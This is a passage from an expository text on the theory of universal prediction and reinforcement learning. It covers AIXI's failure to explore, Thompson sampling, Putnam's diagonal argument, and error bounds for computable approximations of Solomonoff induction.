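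### Choices that fix all later payoffs

In every game so far, an agent could make up for a bad start, because its choice in one round had no effect on later rounds. A one-round trap makes a bad start permanent. In the first round the agent chooses x, which is +1 or −1. The source then chooses y, also +1 or −1, and the agent gets xy points in every later round, whatever it does.

Suppose the agent chooses +1 with probability q. The source sets y = +1 if q is at most 1/2, and y = −1 otherwise. The agent's expected payoff is then at most zero in every later round, while one of the two programs "choose +1" and "choose −1" gets 1 point per round. That program's payoff rate stays at least 1 above the agent's.

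The weighted agent does no better. From the second round on, it may give nearly all the weight to the strategy that made the right first choice, but by then following that strategy earns nothing extra. The agent's regret bound assumes that each round's payoff depends only on that round's choice.

This failure can occur without a hypercomputer. "y is always +1" and "y is always −1" are both very simple rules, and no agent can do well under both. An agent that knows which rule holds chooses correctly, but one that must learn it gets its only evidence too late to use it.

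### AIXI

Hutter's AIXI, introduced in 2000, extends Solomonoff induction to games in which an agent's actions can affect later observations and rewards. In each round the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Each hypothesis in the mixture is now an environment, a rule that gives the probabilities of observations and rewards for every history of actions. As with M, simpler environments have more weight. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total of future rewards under this mixture, discounting later rewards so that the total stays finite.

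According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. It may still do badly in an individual environment. The claim about payoff rates is about each source separately, so the corresponding question is whether AIXI eventually does as well as possible in every computable environment.

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) distinguishes strong and weak asymptotic optimality. An agent's value at a given time is its expected discounted reward from then on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the difference between its value and the best possible value tends to zero in every environment. Weak asymptotic optimality, which is closer to a comparison of payoff rates, requires the average of that difference over time to tend to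 zero.

#### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal. Orseau disproved this in 2010 in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* and extended the result to agents with any other fixed prior. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key idea of the proof is to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

A small example shows how this can happen. Action A always pays 0.5. Action B pays nothing for three rounds, and then either pays 1 for ever or continues to pay nothing. Suppose the agent gives the good case a probability of 0.3, and a reward one round later is worth 0.9 times as much. Continuing with A has a value of 0.5. Trying B for three rounds, and returning to A if it fails, has a value of

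0.9³ × (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.47.

The agent therefore chooses A. Since A provides no information about B, the probability stays at 0.3 and the agent chooses A forever. If B is good, the agent earns half of what it could have.

This can't happen in a prediction game, because the next bit reveals the payoff of every possible choice. An agent in a general environment sees only the results of its own actions. AIXI learns to predict those results correctly. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) notes that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value, but that this convergence doesn't extend to actions it never takes.

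#### What no agent can do

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, for any computable discounting. In one environment, "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop choosing "down" many times in a row. A second environment is the same, except that after that point a long enough run of "down" leads to a reward of 1 forever. The agent never finds this reward, and its value stays at least 1/4 below the best possible.

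They also show that no computable agent of this kind is even weakly optimal. Their environment gives a reward of 1 whenever the action differs from the one the agent's program would choose, and 0 otherwise. This is the same construction as the contradicting sequence, but here the environment is computable because the agent is.

An uncomputable agent can be weakly optimal if it keeps exploring. Lattimore and Hutter construct one for deterministic environments with rewards discounted by a constant factor per round. It normally acts on the first environment in a fixed list that fits everything it has seen. In round n, it starts a burst of about ln n random actions with probability 1/n. On average, it explores for only about 100 of the first million rounds, but the bursts never stop and keep getting longer, so it eventually finds any better course of action. For some discounting rules that give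 more weight to the distant future, no agent is even weakly optimal.

#### Priors that prevent exploration

For prediction, switching to another universal machine changes the bound on M's errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee. To any universal mixture, they add a "dogmatic" environment built around a computable policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. This environment behaves like the original mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, and gives zero reward forever after the first deviation.

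In this construction, the dogmatic environment has weight 1/2 and the original mixture has weight ε/2. The two make the same predictions while the agent follows the policy, so the evidence never changes their relative weights. For ε = 0.01, the dogmatic environment keeps about 99% of the total weight. The value of deviating is at most 0.0099, so AIXI follows the policy whenever the policy's expected value is above 0.01.

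The policy can be poor. If it predicts only every third bit correctly, AIXI does the same and is right a third of the time, less often than a coin flip. The machine behind this prior can run an ordinary machine's programs with about 7 extra bits, so in this respect it is close to an ordinary one. An AIXI that cares only about the next reward is the exception, because no threat of later punishment can affect it. It predicts sequences successfully.

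Leike and Hutter also show that every policy is Pareto-optimal over all computable environments. If a rival policy does better in one environment, there is another computable environment that leads to a point where the two policies act differently, and from then on gives a reward of 1 to the original policy and 0 to the rival. They conclude that AIXI's optimality is relative to the choice of universal machine.

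### Thompson sampling

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that explores by picking an environment at random according to the current weights. The agent acts optimally for that environment until most of the discounted reward has passed, then picks again. In the example with actions A and B, each pick has a 30% chance of being the environment in which B is good, so the agent soon tries B.

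They prove that the expected difference between this agent's value and the best possible value tends to zero in every environment of a countable class, such as the class of all computable environments. An agent without randomness cannot achieve this. The result is weaker than strong asymptotic optimality, because the agent can keep making exploratory moves that reduce its reward, as long as the probability of these moves tends to zero.

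*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proves a related result for AIQI, an agent that predicts its future rewards directly instead of modelling the environment. If AIQI's prior gives positive weight to the truth, its value eventually comes within any chosen ε of the best possible.

These results don't remove the one-round trap. Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best anyone could do from its current position, and after a wrong first choice all actions are equally bad. The agent then counts as optimal even though it loses a point every round. Leike and colleagues point out this weakness, and add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it contains something valuable.

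They still obtain a result about payoff rates by assuming that the agent can recover from mistakes. If it acts badly for t rounds and then switches to the best policy, the difference between its expected value and what that value would have been without the mistakes must tend to zero as t grows. With this assumption and some conditions on the discounting, the regret divided by the number of rounds tends to zero. They give no rate of convergence, and say that one is probably impossible for such general environments without further assumptions.

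Thompson sampling can also lose many more points than AIXI loses through caution. Suppose one slot machine pays 0.999 points every round. Of 100 other machines, one pays 1 point every round and the rest pay nothing, but the agent doesn't know which one pays. Over 100 rounds, an agent that always uses the first machine falls 0.1 points behind the best possible total. Thompson sampling tries about 50 of the others before it finds the best one and falls about 50 points behind.

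## Replacing the ideal predictor with one that can be computed

The guarantees for computable sources apply to an agent that uses M, but no program can calculate M's predictions, so predicting actual data requires a computable substitute. A substitute can keep the guarantees for a fair coin, or for any set of sources that a program can list, but not for all computable sources.

### How close a program can get to M

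A program can approximate M(x) by running all programs in parallel and adding 2⁻ˡᵉⁿᵍᵗʰ to a running total whenever one finishes printing x. The total never falls, and it converges to M(x). But we can't tell how far the total still is from M(x), because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print x.

Predictions are harder to approximate because each one is a ratio of two such values. Leike and Hutter proved that no program can approximate these ratios from below, and Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. Suppose a program could. We could then build a sequence by writing 1s until the program confirms that M gives another 1 a probability above 1/2, then writing a 0, and repeating these steps forever. Each run of 1s ends, because a sequence that continued with 1s forever would be computable and M would learn to predict it. The whole sequence is therefore computable, yet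 M gives each of its infinitely many 0s a probability below 1/2. This is impossible, because on a computable sequence M gives the next bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most k times.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* lists both M's predictions and the normalised M as only limit computable. This means that a program can produce estimates that converge to the right value, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one. Anyone using them has to decide when to stop. Sterkenburg points out that if a program can make that decision, the result is just another computable predictor. Otherwise, the method can't really be carried out.

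### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to set out formal rules for inductive reasoning. Putnam required a method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, and he showed that no method can do both.

For any computable predictor p, we can construct a sequence in which p gives every bit a probability of at most 1/2. We choose the bits one at a time. If p gives a 1 a probability below 1/2, given the bits so far, the next bit is a 1. Otherwise, it is a 0.

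The sequence is computable, because a program can run p to get each prediction and then apply the rule. So the source that always prints this sequence is also computable. On this source, p's error is at least 1/2 in every round, so the errors do not converge to zero and the sum of their squares is infinite.

If a program can only approximate p's probabilities, it can calculate the probability for round t to within 2⁻ᵗ and choose the bit that looks less likely. p then gives this bit a probability of at most 1/2 + 2⁻ᵗ, so its error is at least 1/2 − 2⁻ᵗ, and this lower bound still approaches 1/2.

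Laplace's rule gives a simple example. Its probability of a 1 starts at 1/2, so the sequence starts with a 0. That lowers the probability to 1/3, so the next bit is a 1, which brings the probability back to 1/2. The sequence continues alternating 0 and 1 forever, while the rule's predictions approach 1/2.

Adding the sequence to the predictor as a new hypothesis does not solve the problem, because the new predictor is also computable and so has its own diagonal sequence. For example, an equal mixture of Laplace's rule and "0101…" learns the alternating sequence, but its diagonal sequence is 10 followed by 010101….

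The payoff claim fails along with the predictions. If a computable agent makes forced guesses without randomising, a program can print the opposite of each guess. The agent then earns nothing, while the informed agent earns 1 point every round. An agent that randomises does better, but it is still right at most half the time on average if the source always prints the bit the agent is less likely to guess.

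M's agent makes only finitely many wrong guesses on each of these sequences. If the computable agent's program has 1,000 bits, the program for the opposite sequence is only a fixed number of bits, c, longer, so M's agent makes at most 1,000 + c wrong guesses.

### What a computable predictor can keep

For the fair coin alone, the problem is trivial because a predictor that always states 1/2 has no error. More generally, suppose a program can list a set of sources, calculate the probabilities each one assigns to data, and give them positive weights that add up to 1. The weighted mixture of these sources is computable and dominates each of them, so the regret bounds hold for every source on the list, with its weight in place of 2⁻ᵏ. Putnam's argument shows that no such list can contain every computable source.

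Longer lists need longer programs. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* considers predictors that guess each bit, and counts a sequence as predicted if every guess is correct from some round onwards. For every n, some predictor that needs little more than n bits can predict all sequences of complexity up to n bits.

A computable predictor can store the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. Before each round, it runs all programs of up to n bits until that many of them have printed enough bits to cover the next round. It then predicts with the first of these whose output matches the data so far. Programs that stop printing will eventually have printed too few bits to be included. After that, each wrong guess eliminates a program, so the number of wrong guesses is finite.

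A predictor that is eventually right about every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least about n, because its diagonal sequence is only slightly more complex than the predictor itself. A simple predictor can still succeed on some very complex sequences. For example, "always guess 0" is eventually right about a sequence of a million patternless bits followed by 0s.

Another way to get a list is to admit only programs that make each prediction within a time limit. This can lower the payoff rate, because some sources are easy to simulate but hard to predict. Suppose that in each round a source draws a random string s. With probability 0.9, it prints a hash of s, which is easy to calculate from s but hard to reverse. Otherwise it prints random bits. It then reveals s. Before seeing s, the player may take 0.5 points or bet that the printed bits are the hash of s, which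 earns 1 point if correct.

Betting earns 0.9 points per round on average. But an agent with a time limit can't work out s from its hash. If it first predicts s and then uses that prediction to value the bet, it concludes that a match is almost impossible and takes the 0.5 points. It then earns 0.4 points less per round than it would by betting, for as long as the game lasts. An agent that predicts the payoff directly, from how often bets would have won in the past, avoids this loss.

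### Predictors that are close to the ideal mixture

Li and Teng examined how much of the guarantee still holds for a predictor close to the ideal one. Their ideal predictor is the mixture over all computable sources, without the leaky hypotheses. They assume that, for sequences drawn from this mixture, the relative entropy between the mixture and the predictor over all rounds is at most η bits. They have in mind, for example, a neural network trained on such sequences, where η is the network's average extra log loss.

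They prove that the predictor's expected squared errors have a finite sum on every computable source. If the source has weight 2⁻ᵏ, the sum is at most

1.097 (k + η2ᵏ).

This total counts the squared errors for both outcomes, so for bits it is twice the quantity that was at most 0.347k for M. The next table counts errors this way throughout.

| k | Bound for the exact mixture | Bound for a predictor with η = 0.001 |
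| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 6.9 | 12 |
| 20 | 13.9 | 1,170 |
| 30 | 20.8 | 1.2 million |

The factor 2ᵏ appears because η is an average over sequences from all sources, and only a fraction w = 2⁻ᵏ of them come from the source in question. The predictor may do much worse than the mixture on that fraction and slightly better on the rest. It can't do much better on the rest, though. The mixture gives those sequences at least 1 − w times the probability that their own weighted average gives them, so the predictor can gain at most log₂[1/(1 − w)] bits on them. Multiplied by their share, 1 − w, this gain is at most 1.44w bits. The predictor's loss to the mixture on the source's own sequences is therefore at most (η + 1.44w)/w bits. The mixture itself loses at most k bits to the source, so the predictor's total relative entropy from the source is at most

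k + η2ᵏ + 1.44 bits.

The proof by Li and Teng is longer and multiplies k + η2ᵏ by 1.58 instead of adding 1.44. Either bound implies that the payoff rates still converge on every computable source, but convergence may be very slow. For k = 30 and η = 0.001, the relative entropy may be as high as 744,000 nats, and the Merhav–Feder bound on the regret falls to 0.01 points per round only after about 15 billion rounds, compared with about 420,000 rounds for the exact mixture.

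#### Why the bound can't be much smaller

An example from Li and Teng shows how a predictor can be close to the mixture and still do badly. In the example, a source prints one fixed sequence, and the mixture gives some beginning of that sequence a probability of 2⁻³⁰. The predictor copies the mixture everywhere except in the N rounds after this beginning, where it gives a probability of 1/2 as long as the sequence continues.

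A sequence drawn from the mixture reaches any of these rounds with probability at most 2⁻³⁰, and the predictor loses at most 1 bit in each. With N such rounds, η is therefore at most N × 2⁻³⁰, so η = 0.001 allows about 1.07 million of them. A sequence from the source reaches all of them, and in each one the predictor assigns probability 1/2 to a bit that is certain. Together, these rounds add about 537,000 to the total squared error.

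They prove that infinitely many sources allow an error of order k + η2ᵏ. The sources in their proof first print a string with almost no pattern, then only 0s. The opening string accounts for nearly all of the source's complexity, so the mixture has little left to learn after that string. The approximate predictor can still fail at that point, because so few sequences drawn from the mixture begin with that string.

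#### The average over sources

The result is much better when we take a weighted average over the sources. The extra squared error from using the approximate predictor is then at most η ln 2, or about 0.0007 for η = 0.001. To prove this, note that the mixture's prediction is the weighted mean of the sources' predictions. The average squared distance from a set of numbers to any given number equals their average squared distance to their mean plus the squared distance from the mean to the given number. The extra error therefore equals the squared distance between the approximate predictor's prediction and the mixture's.

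This is consistent with the error of about 537,000 in the example, because that source has a weight of at most 2⁻³⁰ and its error therefore adds at most about 0.0005 to the average. The average is reassuring for someone who will face many sources drawn according to these weights, but it doesn't rule out a large error on a single complicated source.

Li and Teng suggest reducing the worst errors by training on the square of the logarithmic loss, or on a higher power, so that rare large losses count for more. With the square, the term η/w becomes √(η/w), where η now measures the excess in the squared loss. The drawback is an extra term that grows like the logarithm of the number of rounds.

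#### Every computable predictor is infinitely far away

Putnam's argument restricts which predictors can satisfy the theorem's assumption. If a computable predictor had a finite η, the sum of its squared errors would be finite on every computable source. But the sum is infinite on the predictor's own diagonal sequence, which is computable. So the relative entropy between the ideal mixture and any computable predictor must be infinite.

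The distance η may take a very long time to become noticeable. On n rounds of its diagonal sequence, the predictor loses about n bits. This loss is at most k + η2ᵏ + 1.44, where k is the complexity of the sequence, so η over those rounds is at least about (n − k)/2ᵏ. If k is 1,000, this lower bound is only about 10⁻²⁸¹ bits after 10²⁰ rounds. The true distance may be much larger, but we can infer little about its size over a run of practical length from its being infinite in the limit. Over a fixed number of rounds, a computable predictor can have a small η, and the bounds then apply to those rounds.

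### Neth's dilemma

Critics of Solomonoff induction often object that M depends on the choice of universal machine and that nobody can compute it. In response, defenders point out that the predictors for any two universal machines converge with probability 1, and that programs can approximate M. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that a defender can't rely on both answers.

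The convergence theorem requires that every event with positive probability under one predictor also have positive probability under the other. The versions of M for different machines meet this condition because they dominate one another. Two computable predictors may not meet it, because each gives probability zero to its own diagonal sequence, to which the other may give a positive probability.

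For example, if one predictor always assigns probability 1/2 to the next bit being 0, its diagonal sequence is all 0s. Let the other predictor be an equal mixture of the fair coin and the hypothesis "every bit is 0", so that it gives an endless run of 0s a probability of 1/2 from the start. After twenty 0s, the mixture gives another 0 a probability above 99.9999%, while the first predictor still gives it 1/2. The gap is even larger for the probability that all later bits will be 0s, which is nearly 1 under the mixture and zero under the first predictor. Both gaps widen as more 0s appear.

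Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart (2018) that generalises the example. If one predictor gives positive probability to an event to which another gives probability zero, the first must also give positive probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they receive the same data.

A defender could accept only approximations that agree on which events are impossible. But those approximations would all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, and Solomonoff induction was supposed to assume only computability. A referee suggested another defence, in which a person's real probabilities are M's and the approximations are only tools for reporting them. Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold probabilities it can't compute, since it seems able to represent and act on only computable ones.

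Sterkenburg adds that the advice to approximate M rules out very little, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation of M for some choice of universal machine and time limit. We therefore can't tell how well a predictor will do just from knowing that it approximates M.

The dilemma is a serious problem for the claim about all computable sources, but not for the claim about a fair coin. If two computable mixtures both include the true source, their predictions converge to the true probabilities, and so to each other. The two predictors in the example agree as soon as the coin produces its first 1. The dilemma matters when at least one approximation leaves out the true source, and nobody can rule this out for every computable source at once.

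### Why no program can say when the errors will end

Even when a computable predictor converges, it may be impossible to compute a bound on its errors after a given round. A 2019 theorem proves this for every computable sequence. For the sequence of all 0s, for example, the theorem provides a computable predictor ν. If another computable predictor dominates ν, no program can compute a bound that falls steadily to zero and always stays above the probability that predictor gives to a 1.

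To construct ν, consider every self-delimiting program that eventually halts. If a program of ℓ bits halts at step t, give weight 2⁻ℓ to the hypothesis that the sequence has its first 1 in round t. Give the remaining weight to the sequence of all 0s. One can calculate the weight for round t by running the programs of up to t bits for t steps, so ν is computable. (The standard convention is that a program takes at least as many steps as it has bits.)

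Suppose the other predictor gives every string at least 1/C of the probability that ν gives it. If an ℓ-bit program halts at step t, the predictor must then give a 1 a probability of at least 2⁻ℓ/C after t − 1 zeros. Now suppose someone could compute an upper bound on this probability that decreases to zero as t grows. To find out whether an ℓ-bit program ever halts, they could find the first round in which the bound is below 2⁻ℓ/C and run the program for that many steps. If it hasn't halted by then, it never will, because halting later would push the probability above the bound. This method would decide whether any given program halts, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists.

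The theorem is consistent with the limits on the number of large errors. The probabilities that the predictor gives to a 1 have a finite sum, and we can use the weight of the all-0s sequence to calculate an upper limit on how many of them exceed 0.1. But no program can calculate the round after which they all stay below a given small value. This is because a sufficiently general predictor must give non-negligible weight to many hypotheses that agree with the true source for a very long time and then depart from it. M's uncomputability isn't the cause, since the theorem is about computable predictors.

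Payoff rates are easier to handle than individual predictions. A late error affects only a few rounds out of many, so the average regret still has the explicit bound √(2k ln 2/n). Anyone who knows an upper limit on k can calculate how many rounds bring this bound below any chosen positive value.

### What "quickly" depends on

The original claim was that the payoff rate converges quickly. The speed depends on k, the complexity of the source, and no program can calculate k for every source. If one could, a short program could use it to find and output the first source with a complexity above a million bits. That short program would describe the source in far fewer than a million bits, which contradicts the source's complexity.

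The bounds can still be used, because the length of any program that calculates the source's probabilities is an upper limit on k. The bounds remain valid with that length in place of k, though they are larger than necessary if a shorter program exists. To apply them to a fair coin, one can choose a universal machine, write a program for the coin and count its bits.

The choice of machine has a larger effect. Suppose the fair coin has complexity 10 on one machine and 1,010 on another. Switching from the first machine to the second raises the limit on the expected number of errors above 0.1 from 347 to about 35,000. For any source with these two complexities, the switch also raises the number of rounds needed to guarantee a regret of at most 0.01 points per round from about 139,000 to about 14 million.

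Defenders reply that the penalty is a constant, at most the length of a translator program, so the penalty per round goes to zero. This is correct for M, and it is enough for a claim about the limit.

Critics reply that every actual run is finite, and that a constant can determine its outcome. Sterkenburg explains that the difference in complexity per bit between two machines disappears as strings get longer only if the machines are fixed first. Neth notes that convergence in the long run gives no reason to prefer one prediction to another after a finite amount of data. After a long string of 0s, M predicts another 0 if it uses a "natural" machine, but a 1 if it uses a "gruesome" machine on which "0s up to now, then 1s" has the shorter program.

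A gruesome machine can cause only a limited number of wrong guesses. Suppose that "only 0s" takes 1,005 bits on some machine, while "a thousand 0s, then only 1s" takes 5 bits. After a thousand 0s, the hypothesis that predicts a switch has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of the other, so M's agent may well guess 1. If the next bit is a 0, the agent has made one wrong guess and the data have eliminated the hypothesis. Further mistakes would require more short programs for later switches. The total can't exceed k, which is 1,005 here, so M's agent makes at most 1,005 wrong guesses on the sequence of all 0s, whatever short programs the machine contains. Defenders can point out that this number is negligible in a billion rounds, but in a run of a thousand rounds the bound allows the agent to be wrong every time.

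The defenders' reply is much weaker for approximate predictors. For the exact mixture, a machine that raises a source's complexity from 10 to 30 bits raises the bound on the squared errors from 6.9 to 20.8. For a predictor with η = 0.001, the same 20 bits raise the bound from 12 to 1.2 million, because the complexity appears in an exponent. Averaging over sources doesn't remove the problem if the weights come from a different machine. Li and Teng show that if a c-bit translator connects the two machines, the extra error is at most of order c + 4ᶜη. For c = 20, 4ᶜ is about 1.1 trillion, so this guarantee is useful only if η is about a trillionth of a bit or less.
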